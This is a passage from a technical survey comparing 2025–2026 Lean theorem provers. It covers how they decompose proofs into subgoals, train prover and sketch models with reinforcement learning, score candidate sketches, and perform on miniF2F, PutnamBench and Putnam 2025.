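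Gödel's Poetry, which Davis developed at about the same time, uses a similar design. A program extracts the subgoals from the sketch's syntax tree, and the system works through all subgoals at one level before it goes deeper. If a branch goes beyond 20 levels, or if six corrections fail to make a sketch compile, the system returns to an earlier goal in the tree and has GPT-5 split it differently. Davis reports 90.4% on miniF2F, but this is the score of the system's prover model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, without decomposition. He expects recursion to improve the score significantly but writes that this version has "yet to be fully benchmarked".

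### From a tree to a graph

HILBERT's subgoals form a tree, in which each subgoal belongs to the sketch that introduced it. If two branches need the same lemma, HILBERT may prove it twice, and this repeated work can grow quickly. Suppose a statement P(k) depends on P(k − 1) and P(k − 2), as is common in proofs about recurrences. A tree search from P(10) down to P(1) and P(0) visits 177 goals, although only 11 are different. Kung and colleagues suspected this kind of repetition when they ran HILBERT on harder problems in 2026, with up to seven days per run.

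The prover LEAP keeps its goals in a graph with two kinds of node. An OR node is a goal, which LEAP can prove with a single direct proof or a single successful decomposition. An AND node is a decomposition, which succeeds only when LEAP has proved all of its lemmas. For example, a theorem T might follow from A and B together, or from B and C together. T is then an OR node with two AND nodes below it, and both point to the same node for B. If A is too hard to prove, LEAP can switch to the other decomposition and keep its proof of B.

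The graph must not contain a cycle. Lean will accept one sketch that derives A from B and another that derives B from A, but together they prove neither A nor B. Before adding a sketch to the graph, LEAP checks that no goal would depend on itself.

For each open goal, LEAP looks up the statement and related lemmas in the graph, then tries to prove the goal directly. If this fails, it drafts a decomposition and turns it into a sketch, which both Lean and a reviewer (a language model that judges the decomposition) must accept. LEAP then works on the new lemmas, going deeper into one branch before it tries another. A draft can also propose lemmas that the current sketch does not use, and LEAP keeps their statements in the graph in case a later goal needs them.

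The table shows the share of Lean-IMO-Bench problems each prover solved in 2026. It includes a version of LEAP that follows the same steps but doesn't share lemmas between branches. Each prover had two runs per problem. HILBERT used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its general-purpose model in this test, and LEAP also uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Aristotle is a proprietary prover that performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, and Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent adapted to Lean.

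| Prover | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| HILBERT | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| LEAP, tree without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP, full graph | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved three more of the 30 Basic problems and five more of the 30 Advanced ones with the graph than with the tree. The sample is small, and another pair of runs might give a different margin, but the graph did at least as well as the tree in every area. Four of the five extra Advanced problems were in algebra and number theory, where LEAP with the graph solved every problem. It solved only one geometry problem in each set. Olympiad geometry is known to be hard to formalize in Lean without special tools.

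The graph accounts for only part of LEAP's lead over HILBERT. With a tree in place of the graph, LEAP still solved twice as many Basic problems as HILBERT and six times as many Advanced ones. Kung and colleagues attribute this to LEAP alternating between drafts and Lean code and checking each step of the search.

Kung and colleagues gave LEAP a much longer proof, an informal argument of about 20 pages for part of a problem posed by Donald Knuth. The problem asks whether the arcs of a certain directed graph can form three separate cycles that each visit every vertex. LEAP broke the argument into a graph of lemmas and produced over 5,000 lines of verified Lean.

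### Cutting subgoals out of a failed proof

HILBERT and LEAP choose the subgoals first and then try to prove them. A prover can instead write a complete formal proof, check it in Lean, and replace only the parts that fail with placeholders, which leaves a sketch that compiles. If a model had proved h1 correctly in the example above but made a mistake in its proof of h2, this method would keep the proof of h1 and leave h2 as the only subgoal. DSP+ repairs its sketches in a similar way.

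*APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) builds a whole prover around this method. A model writes a proof, and fixed rules correct common syntax errors, such as keywords from an older version of Lean. APOLLO then compiles the proof, finds an error and either deletes the faulty line or block or inserts `sorry`. It repeats this until the file compiles, then tries Lean's automatic tactics on each gap. Each remaining gap becomes a new lemma, for which the model writes up to 32 proofs, and APOLLO repairs failed proofs in the same way, up to a set recursion depth. In one of the paper's examples, a proof by OpenAI's o4-mini had six gaps once it compiled. Automatic tactics closed four of them, and another round with the model closed the other two.

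The table shows APOLLO's effect on the miniF2F test set in 2025. For APOLLO, the number of samples is an average per problem.

| Model | Alone | With APOLLO |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.7% (25,600 samples) | 65.6% (362) |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 70.8% (1,024) | 75.0% (307) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.9% (128) | 84.9% (63) |
| o3-mini | 24.6% (32) | 40.2% (8) |

The savings look larger than they are, because the figures for the models alone are fixed limits, while APOLLO's averages include easy problems that it finished quickly. The strongest model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, also benefited little. At about 64 samples, it solved 84.0% alone, roughly two problems fewer than with APOLLO. Ospanov and colleagues emphasize that general-purpose models rose from 3–7% to over 40% with APOLLO, but the models had only one attempt without it. The 24.6% in the table is a fairer baseline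 for o3-mini. The researchers also acknowledge that APOLLO's repairs are less likely to succeed if the first proof's strategy is wrong.

*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao et al., 2026) applies the method with a stronger model and argues for it in general terms. After a failed proof, most provers either keep correcting the text or discard it and plan again. Repeated correction produces a growing record of code and error messages that distracts the model from the remaining errors, and each fix may introduce new ones. Planning again may discard an almost entirely correct proof because of one small mistake in Lean.

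MechMath first has Gemini 3.1 Pro write a draft and improve it until it passes three separate checks by the same model or reaches a limit of 16 rounds. The model then turns the draft into a complete Lean proof and gets up to four rounds to correct it. If errors remain, MechMath replaces the innermost faulty block with `sorry` and immediately recompiles the file. One mistake in Lean can cause dozens of error messages in correct code further down, so removing every part with an error message would discard much of the valid proof. Each gap then becomes a separate theorem, which MechMath treats like the original problem. If a subgoal produces an exact copy of itself, MechMath counts this as no progress and tries a formal proof again, giving up after a set number of such retries.

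On miniF2F, MechMath matched HILBERT's 99.2% with at most 512 model calls per problem, compared with HILBERT's 11,300. But HILBERT used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the whole saving can't be attributed to MechMath's method. A fairer comparison ran both systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 40 number theory problems from ProverBench, another Lean benchmark. MechMath solved 24 and HILBERT solved 16. Four of the 40 problems turned out to be faulty.

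Qiu and colleagues also found that MechMath's proof trees were wider and shallower than those of other provers on four problems from the 2025 IMO. This saves time because a prover can work on subgoals at the same level in parallel. MechMath took 197 minutes per problem on average, compared with a reported 273 for Numina-Lean-Agent, though it was slower on two of the four.

To test the decomposition itself, the researchers compared three strategies on the first four problems of Putnam 2025, with a limit of 128 model calls each. MechMath solved all four. Repeatedly correcting one proof solved three, and the hardest of these took 518 minutes and cost about $56, compared with 114 minutes and about $20 for MechMath. Writing independent formal proofs from a single draft solved none. This is good evidence against repeatedly correcting one proof, although four problems is a very small sample. The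 comparison is less informative about new plans, because the strategy that solved none never tried a different decomposition.

A new plan is sometimes necessary. In one MechMath run, a lemma required a proof that y(π − y)/π ≤ sin y for y between 0 and π/2. The model tried to go through 2y/π, which is indeed at most sin y on this interval. That left the claim

y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π,

whose proof Lean rejected, so MechMath put a placeholder there. For positive y, the claim is equivalent to y ≥ π − 2 ≈ 1.14, and it fails for smaller values. At y = 0.5 the left side is about 0.42 and the right side about 0.32. The lemma was true, but no proof could fill this gap. MechMath has the model check each subgoal before trying to prove it, and the check found this counterexample. In such cases MechMath returns the whole proof to the model for correction.

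In the DSP experiments of 2022, writing new drafts also worked better than writing more sketches of old ones, but models were much weaker then, and DSP could not repair a sketch. Splitting a theorem into subgoals is likely to work best when a model usually finds a sound strategy but fails on the Lean details.

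## How do recent provers divide the work between informal and formal models?

HILBERT uses a general-purpose model to write the draft and the sketch, and an existing prover model to prove most of the subgoals. Other systems divide the work differently, and some of their developers trained models for one particular part of it. The systems can be compared by where the draft, the sketch and the subgoal proofs come from, and by which models the developers trained and on what signal.

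### Decomposition as a source of training data

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) used decomposition to train a prover model. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that also wrote the sketches for DSP+, produces the draft and the sketch in one output. It analyses the problem in ordinary language, splits the proof into steps, and states each step in Lean as a `have` line that ends in `sorry`. A 7-billion-parameter prover model then tries to prove each subgoal, using the earlier ones as hypotheses. Proof search takes many attempts, so using a small model saves compute.

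Ren and colleagues then selected problems that the small prover could not prove whole, even though it had proved all their subgoals. They joined the subgoal proofs into a complete proof and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about the problem. This gave them hundreds of examples in which an informal plan leads to a formal proof with the same structure. (Kimina-Prover's developers worked in the opposite direction, starting from complete formal proofs and having a general-purpose model write reasoning that could have led to them.) DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a single model with 671 billion parameters, learned from these examples to reason about a theorem in ordinary language and then write the whole Lean proof.

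The subgoals also served as training problems. Most attempts at a hard theorem fail, and the model learns little from them. Subgoals are easier theorems on the same subject, so Ren and colleagues added them to the training set in two versions, with and without the earlier subgoals as hypotheses. In the n² + n example, the second subgoal would appear once with h1 as a hypothesis and once alone. They then used expert iteration, in which the current model attempts the remaining unsolved problems and the next model trains on the proofs that Lean accepts.

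The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. Each received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compares the 32 proofs for a problem, so a problem provides no training signal if all of them succeed or all fail. Ren and colleagues therefore chose problems that were hard for the model but solvable.

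This reward doesn't depend on the plan. A model could plan three lemmas, prove the theorem another way and still earn the full reward. Ren and colleagues found that proofs often departed from the decomposition in the model's reasoning, so early in training they added a consistency reward, which penalizes a proof that leaves out any of the planned `have` lemmas. A plan that contains a false lemma then can't earn the full reward, because no correct proof can include that lemma. Training therefore favors plans whose lemmas the model can prove. Ren and colleagues report that the change improved proof accuracy, especially for theorems that need many steps.

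In April 2025, the finished model solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. It solved only 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench. Ren and colleagues also tried it on 15 problems from recent editions of the AIME, an American high-school competition. Given the correct answers, it proved 6 of them, while DeepSeek-V3 found the answers to 8 in ordinary language, by majority vote over several tries. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap between formal and informal reasoning is narrowing, although proving a given answer is a different task from finding one.

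### A model trained to write sketches

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, from December 2025, has a separate model for each job. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, call the three models agents:

- The natural-language prover, which started as ByteDance's general-purpose model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes a draft as a series of lemmas.
- The sketch model reads the formal statement and the draft. It writes a Lean sketch in which each lemma is a separate theorem with a placeholder.
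- The agentic prover proves the lemmas. It is a prover model that can call Lean, a search engine over Mathlib, and Python while it works.

Earlier prover models sent Lean either a single tactic or a whole proof at a time. The agentic prover usually sends one lemma, which stays available once Lean accepts it, so the model doesn't have to write it again. One attempt can use up to 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls. If the prover runs out, it can summarize its progress and start again from the summary. Chen and colleagues write pass@3×3 for three attempts with up to three such rounds each.

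The agentic prover was trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and −1 for anything else. The training set excluded problems that the model already solved easily or could not solve under any prompt. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the remaining problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. The model searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on the graduate algebra problems of FATE-H, but only once or twice on Putnam problems, which depend less on library theorems.

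#### The sketch reward

The sketch model needs a different signal, because Lean accepts useless sketches too. Chen and colleagues define its reward as

R = +1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7,
R = −1 otherwise.

Here N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is the score from Lean, which checks the structure of the sketch, and S_NL is a quality score from a language model. The natural-language prover first examines each lemma, and S_NL is set to −1 if it judges any of them false. Otherwise, a language model rates the whole sketch on how closely it follows the draft, whether the steps are a suitable size, and whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. The model also looks for statements that fail because of Lean's conventions, such as 1/0 = 0.

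The reward is all or nothing, so a sketch with two excellent lemmas earns −1, the same as a sketch that Lean rejects. The minimum of three lemmas rules out the simplest useless sketch, whose only subgoal is the theorem itself. It would not rule out GPT-5's sketch for the infinitude of primes in Gödel's Poetry, which had five subgoals, one of them the theorem. That sketch would meet the first two conditions, so only the language model's score could keep it from being rewarded.

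Chen and colleagues want the hardest lemma to be strictly easier than the theorem, but they base the reward on a language model's prediction rather than on whether the agentic prover later proves the lemmas. One reason is that they found searching for false lemmas took less compute with the natural-language prover than with a formal one.

#### The prove-or-disprove loop

To prove a theorem, the three agents work in a loop.

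1. The natural-language prover writes a draft, and the sketch model turns it into a sketch.
2. The agentic prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with a budget of pass@3×3.
3. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch.
4. If it can do neither, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when every lemma has a proof or the search reaches its maximum depth of four levels. On PutnamBench, the system could then restart with the lemmas it had already proved and search up to four more levels.

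Step 3 gives the sketch model better information than a failed proof attempt would. If a lemma claims that n − 1 + 1 = n but lacks the hypothesis n ≥ 1, a prover that can only prove statements would use up its budget without revealing why it failed. The agentic prover can prove the negation with n = 0, and Lean's check guarantees that the lemma needs another hypothesis. HILBERT instead relies on a language model's judgement here, which may be wrong.

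#### What the results show about the sketch model

With a compute limit of 10 Nvidia H20 chip-days per problem, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems (87.9%). It also solved 80 of 100 problems in FATE-H and 33 of 100 in FATE-X, the hardest FATE set. The agentic prover alone, with pass@8×8, solved 359 problems in PutnamBench, 57 in FATE-H and 10 in FATE-X.

The full system solved 221 more PutnamBench problems than the prover alone, but it also had drafts, recursion and a different compute budget, so the gain can't be credited to the sketch model alone. Chen and colleagues found that the number of solved problems grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so a larger budget would probably have helped the prover by itself too. A fairer test would give both versions the same budget, or replace the trained sketch model with a general-purpose model and leave everything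 else unchanged.

The evidence for the agentic prover's training is better. On its own, the prover solved more PutnamBench problems than the previous version, Seed-Prover 1.0, which solved 331 using a whole workflow and 18 H20-days per problem. Chen and colleagues say the new prover used substantially less compute.

Seed-Prover 1.5 soon lost its lead on PutnamBench. By 22 December 2025, Logical Intelligence claimed that Aleph had solved 637 of the 672 problems at about $54 per solved problem, with about 17 lemmas in an average proof.

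### Lists of lemmas and proof search

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, prompts a language model in steps to write a draft, rewrite it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, and state the lemmas in Lean (Harmonic Team, *Aristotle*, 2025). The model then uses Lean's error messages to make corrections. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem, for which it can use the proved lemmas. Aristotle therefore doesn't need a sketch that derives the theorem from its subgoals.

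In HILBERT and Seed-Prover 1.5, Lean checks in advance that the subgoals imply the theorem. Aristotle, by contrast, can prove every lemma on its list and still have no proof of the theorem. But it may still prove the theorem when a lemma is false, because the final proof may not use that lemma. This tolerance matters because Harmonic reports that the drafts typically have gaps and that some of the formal statements are still wrong after correction. If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and has the language model revise the list. The prompt includes two possible explanations for the model to consider, that the strategy is wrong or that the steps are too large.

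Aristotle's search uses one large model both as a policy, which proposes the next tactic or short series of tactics, and as a value function, which estimates how promising a goal is. Like a decomposition in LEAP, a tactic succeeds only if Aristotle can prove every goal that the tactic leaves. Aristotle therefore explores the most promising tactic first and starts with the hardest goal that tactic leaves. For example, if a tactic splits "P and Q" into two goals and Q is much harder, Aristotle starts with Q, because any time spent on P is wasted if Q has no proof. Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of a goal, and if it succeeds, it can abandon that branch.

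Harmonic trained Aristotle's search model by reinforcement learning on the results of its own searches. The policy learned from successful proofs, and the value function learned from goals in those proofs and from nearby goals that the search had disproved or failed to prove after much effort. At large scale, Aristotle also trains on the problem it is trying to solve. It attempts the theorem and its lemmas, retrains the model on those attempts, and tries again. Before the 2025 IMO, Harmonic found that this solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search.

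Aristotle's search model is the formal half of the system, but it also reasons in ordinary language before each step and writes comments among the tactics. Harmonic had to force it to write comments early in training, but later the reward for correct proofs was enough to keep it writing them. In July 2025, Aristotle proved five of that year's six IMO problems, with a separate solver for geometry.

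Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus also combines a general-purpose model with a trained prover. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) applies the system to open problems instead of competition problems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes the full version as an evolutionary search over sketches. Language models rate the sketches, and several provers work on them in parallel. The system can also use AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier prover, which was trained by reinforcement learning and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO.

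AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its proof sketches were useful even when it failed. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, mathematicians could focus on the unsolved subgoals because Lean had already checked how the rest of the proof fitted together.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran a basic agent that calls one general-purpose model in a loop, without the evolving sketches or AlphaProof. Moalla and colleagues point out that, with enough repeated attempts, this agent could solve more problems than the full system for the same money.

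### Coding agents that choose their own steps

In the systems above, the developers fixed the order of the main steps. Seed-Prover 1.5 gave its agentic prover a free choice of tools, but only inside a fixed loop of drafting, sketching and proving. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, left nearly all of these decisions to a general coding agent, and trained no model at all. They took Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, and connected it to four kinds of tool:

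- Lean itself, through which the agent can inspect open goals, compile code and try several tactics at the same point.
- LeanDex, a search engine over Mathlib and other Lean libraries.
- An informal prover, which writes drafts. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof and another checks it three times. If any check fails, the first copy revises the proof, for up to 20 rounds.
- A "discussion partner", through which the agent can ask other language models for ideas.

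Claude both writes the sketch and proves the subgoals. It can compile a first attempt before it has a plan, request a draft only when it gets stuck, or return to Mathlib in the middle of a proof. Replacing the model with a newer one requires no training.

Liu and colleagues tested the informal prover on the twelve problems of Putnam 2025. The agent solved eleven problems with it and only four (A1, A2, A4 and B3) without it. On one problem, B4, they also compared two ways of producing the informal proof. The agent completed the formal proof after five rounds when Gemini revised one draft in response to criticism, but had not finished it after ten rounds when Gemini wrote a fresh draft each time.

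The remaining problem, A5, needed a more structured approach. The agent repeatedly got stuck on the problem's central lemma, which states that, among all permutations with a certain property, alternating permutations are the most numerous. Liu and colleagues suspected that the agent's context, the text the model has to process at once, had become too long for it to focus on one goal. They gave the lemma to a separate subagent, which got an informal hint from GPT-5.2 and then worked only on that lemma. The proof took 2,040 minutes, with a budget of about $1,000.

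Longer projects needed planning from the start. When Liu and colleagues asked Claude Code to prove a research theorem directly, it often settled on a poor formulation and got stuck. To formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, they had the agent work from a blueprint, which lists the definitions and lemmas and how they depend on one another. The agent revised the blueprint whenever Lean exposed a missing assumption or a step that was too large. A mathematician and a Lean expert also edited it and added hints. In less than two weeks of intermittent work, they and the agent produced over 8,000 lines of Lean.

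Other projects have used several agents at once. *Lea* (2026) describes LeanMarathon, in which four Codex agents shared an evolving graph of lemmas and proved 258 of them across seven research-level targets. Humans supplied some of the plans for the largest formalizations. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc. that wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify two results on sphere packing. Gauss built on a blueprint prepared by people for dimension 8 and worked from the original paper for dimension 24.

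AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, is harder to classify. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* calls it an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover", without specifying which model drafts, sketches or proves. Liu and colleagues count it among the closed systems that are hard to reproduce. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate checker verifies. The published proofs show that it works with many lemmas. For example, its proof of Putnam problem A3 has 78 theorems in 1,333 lines.

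The table gives the answers to the four questions for each system.

| System | Draft | Sketch | Subgoal proofs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (data pipeline) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7B prover model | Final model: Lean's verdict and, early on, adherence to the plan |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Natural-language prover | Sketch model | Agentic prover | Prover: Lean's verdict. Sketch model: Lean, number of lemmas and a language model's score |
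| Aristotle | Language model | Language model (a list of lemmas) | Search model | Search model: proofs and failures from its own searches |
| AlphaProof Nexus (full) | General-purpose model | General-purpose model | Several provers, including AlphaProof | AlphaProof: reinforcement learning |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3 Pro, on request | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | None |
| AxiomProver | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

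### Results on Putnam 2025

The Putnam competition of 6 December 2025 is useful for comparing these systems because its problems were new and most of the systems attempted them within weeks. The table also includes LEAP and h1, the system of Moalla and colleagues.

| System | Solved (of 12) | Who reported it | Budget or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILBERT, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | Kung and colleagues | Two runs, up to seven days each |
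| Aristotle | 9 | Kung and colleagues | Two runs |
| Aristotle | 10 | Liu and colleagues | 25 to 420 minutes per solved problem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | Self-reported | Up to 40 H20-days per problem, 0.5 to 9 hours each |
| AxiomProver | 12 | Self-reported | 43 to 518 minutes per problem |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | Self-reported | About $1,800 in total, 30 to 2,040 minutes per problem |
| LEAP | 12 | Self-reported | Two runs, 13 to 122 minutes per problem |
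| h1, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | Self-reported | $1,429 in total |
| h1, with GPT-5.2 | 12 | Self-reported | $565 in total |

Self-reporting is less of a problem here than in most of machine learning, because anyone can recompile a published Lean proof. The developers of AxiomProver, Numina-Lean-Agent and LEAP have all released theirs. Axiom also claims to have checked its proofs with SafeVerify, which compares a finished proof with the original statement (Zhao, 2026, *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*). Outsiders cannot check the cost, the number of failed runs or the amount of human help in the same way.

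Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) explains that an official proctor gave the company each half of the exam after that half had begun. AxiomProver solved eight problems within the exam time and the other four over the following days.

The two results for Aristotle differ on three problems. In the figures from Liu and colleagues, it failed on A5 and B4. When Kung and colleagues ran it, it solved B4 but failed on A5, B5 and B6. A difference of one or two problems between systems could therefore easily come from chance or a change of version.

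A5 was the hardest problem for nearly every system. HILBERT, Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 failed to solve it, and AxiomProver, Numina-Lean-Agent and LEAP spent longer on it than on any other problem. LEAP took 822 minutes in total, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, but A5 alone accounts for over half of Numina-Lean-Agent's total. The times are also not directly comparable, because Numina-Lean-Agent did everything in sequence, while Chen and colleagues widened Seed-Prover's parallel search to finish sooner.

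The later entries may also have had an advantage if their models saw solutions in training. According to Moalla and colleagues, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predate the problems or their published solutions, but Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind LEAP, after the competition. Even if Gemini had seen solutions, they were not enough on their own, because its direct attempts without LEAP all failed.

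### Simple loops in late 2026

Numina-Lean-Agent still had a special tool for drafts and a special procedure for A5. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues, mostly at Meta, asked whether a strong model needs either. Their system, h1, gives a single model a Lean file, search tools and immediate feedback after every edit. The model works for a limited number of turns and then submits the file to a checker. If the checker rejects it, a language model summarizes the record, listing what is proved, what failed and which lemmas may help. The model then continues from the same file. It can write a plan or split the theorem into lemmas, but h1 does not require it to.

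With GPT-5.2 alone, h1 solved all twelve Putnam 2025 problems. Its cost on A5 was $81.52, far below Numina-Lean-Agent's $1,000 budget for that problem, but the two systems used different main models. Moalla and colleagues also compared them using the same model, Opus 4.5. h1 solved seven problems, and Numina-Lean-Agent without its informal prover solved four. The budgets in this comparison may not match, since h1's runs cost $1,429 in total, or about $119 per problem, while Numina-Lean-Agent's default budget was about $50 per problem.

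The same figures support using a separate informal prover, at least for models of late 2025. With drafts from Gemini 3 Pro, Numina-Lean-Agent had solved eleven problems on a nominal budget of about $800, excluding the budget for A5. Without them, Opus 4.5 in h1 solved only seven and cost more. With the newer models that Moalla and colleagues tried, the informal prover was no longer necessary for this set. Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each solved all twelve problems in h1 for about $7 to $8 per problem, although the solutions could have been in the training data of all three.

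In the closest comparison between h1 and a fixed workflow, both systems used the openly available model DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 672 problems of PutnamBench. Goedel-Architect, which plans a graph of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them, solved 597 with four attempts and the help of informal proofs. h1 solved 598 in a single run, at an estimated $1.08 per problem compared with $1.47 for Goedel-Architect. The Goedel-Architect paper made the workflow look more valuable than it is by comparing it with a weak baseline. That baseline, a simpler agent, solved only 54.5% of a 200-problem subset with 32 attempts, while h1 solved 89.0% of the full benchmark.

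On open problems, h1 was also competitive with AlphaProof Nexus when both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moalla and colleagues compared them on five Erdős problems that both had solved at least once. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 76% of the time, at an average cost of $317 per success. Its basic agent reached 75.4% for $191 with three attempts, and h1 reached 82.5% for $121 with one. These averages leave out some of the money spent on failures, but including it raised h1's average only to $138. The full AlphaProof Nexus also proved a sixth problem, Erdős 125, while all sixteen of h1's attempts at it ended because Lean ran out of time.

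MerLean, another system with a fixed workflow, also did slightly better than h1 when both used Opus 4.7. It solved 10 of the 23 graduate-level theorems in FormalQualBench, while h1 solved nine at less than half the cost. When Moalla and colleagues switched h1 to Opus 4.8, h1 solved 13. They expect newer models to learn the strategies that workflows now impose.

The design of a simple loop still makes a large difference. AxProverBase, an earlier loop, has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved 69. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's Claude Code solved 63 of the 100 problems in FATE-X using its own tools and 73 using h1's, while h1 solved 83. Claude Code can stop before it has a valid proof, whereas h1 starts another round after every rejection until it reaches the spending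 limit.

These experiments show that developers often don't need to impose a decomposition on a strong model. Decomposition may still be useful, since the model in h1 can split a theorem on its own at any point. h1 also works on a single file. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that very large formalizations need many files and agents that share their results, which a simple loop does not provide.

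By the autumn of 2026, several designs had reached the top of the competition benchmarks. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 PutnamBench problems in one run and the last two after more attempts, matching Aleph's full score. It cost an estimated $17.86 per problem, compared with about $74 for Aleph. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 problems on FATE-X, up from the 33 that Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved in December 2025. AxiomProver, h1 and Humanfia (another simple loop) each proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

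lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses harder problems. Most have a known informal proof, and a program checks every solution that participants submit. On 23 November 2026, Axiom Prover was in first place with 264 solved problems. The theorems under its entry include Mostow rigidity, a central result in geometry, and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl recently proved.

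The ranking counts only solved problems, regardless of cost, and depends on who chooses to submit. It is also unfair to Aristotle, because lean-eval's organizer used it to help prepare the benchmark and usually dropped a problem if a single query produced a proof.

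## How are candidate sketches scored before the subgoals are proved?

Many provers generate several sketches for a theorem and must choose one to work on. Lean's check does not help them choose, because it also accepts sketches whose subgoals are useless, harder than the theorem or copies of it. The surest test of a sketch is to try to prove its subgoals, but this takes too long to do for every candidate. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes Quarry, a prover for Rocq that requests eight sketches at a time and gives its automated prover up to 30 seconds per subgoal. If each sketch had four subgoals, testing all eight sketches could take 16 minutes, but Quarry has 10 minutes for the whole theorem.

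Provers score sketches with an estimate that takes less compute than proving the subgoals. LEAP has a general-purpose model review each sketch, and Quarry uses a small model trained on past successes and failures. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much effort each subgoal will take to prove. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computes a score from a fixed formula and also uses it as a reward to train the model that writes the sketches. Seed-Prover 1.5 similarly trains its sketch model with a reward that depends partly on a language model's grade.

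| System | Input to the score | What the score estimates | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | The goal and its proposed subgoals | Whether the subgoals are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof | None (a prompted general-purpose model) |
| Quarry | 28 measurements of each subgoal | Which sketch is more likely to succeed | Pairs of successful and failed sketches |
| LEVER | Each open goal | The cost of proving it, in dollars | 40 examples in the prompt, then corrections from actual costs |
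| Goedel-Code-Prover | Lean's check, random tests and operator counts | How much simpler the subgoals are than the goal | None (a fixed formula) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | The draft, the sketch and Lean's check | Whether the sketch follows the draft and its lemmas are true and easier | Written criteria for the grade |

### LEAP's reviewer

LEAP's reviewer reads a decomposition after LEAP has proposed its subgoals. If the reviewer rejects it, LEAP tries another strategy. Kung and colleagues tested the reviewer on problem A5 of Putnam 2025. LEAP needed two runs to prove A5 with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it.

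The failed runs contained circular decompositions. In one, the goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. The code below is simplified, with shorter names, and lists the statements in the order LEAP created them. `defA` and `defB` are known facts that relate each set's size to a longer expression.

```lean
-- The goal
theorem same_size : size A = size B := by
  rw [← defA, ← defB]; exact same_expression

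-- Its subgoal, with the definitions unfolded
lemma same_expression : expressionA = expressionB := by
  rw [defA, defB]; exact same_size_again

-- The subgoal of that subgoal
lemma same_size_again : size A = size B := by sorry
```

LEAP unfolded the definitions and then folded them back, which left the original statement under a new name. Both steps are valid, so Lean accepted them. LEAP treated the copy as a new goal and repeated the same decomposition until its budget ran out.

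A simple program could have caught this copy by comparing the statements. MechMath checks for exact copies, and Quarry discards a sketch if a subgoal is identical to its goal. A reviewer is more useful when a subgoal restates the goal in different words or is a new statement that is just as hard.

The evidence for the reviewer's value is thin. If the reviewer made no difference and one of the ten runs happened to succeed, there would still be a 20% chance that it was one of the two runs with the reviewer. The experiment also doesn't estimate how often the reviewer rejects a good decomposition.

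### Ranking sketches by their hardest subgoal

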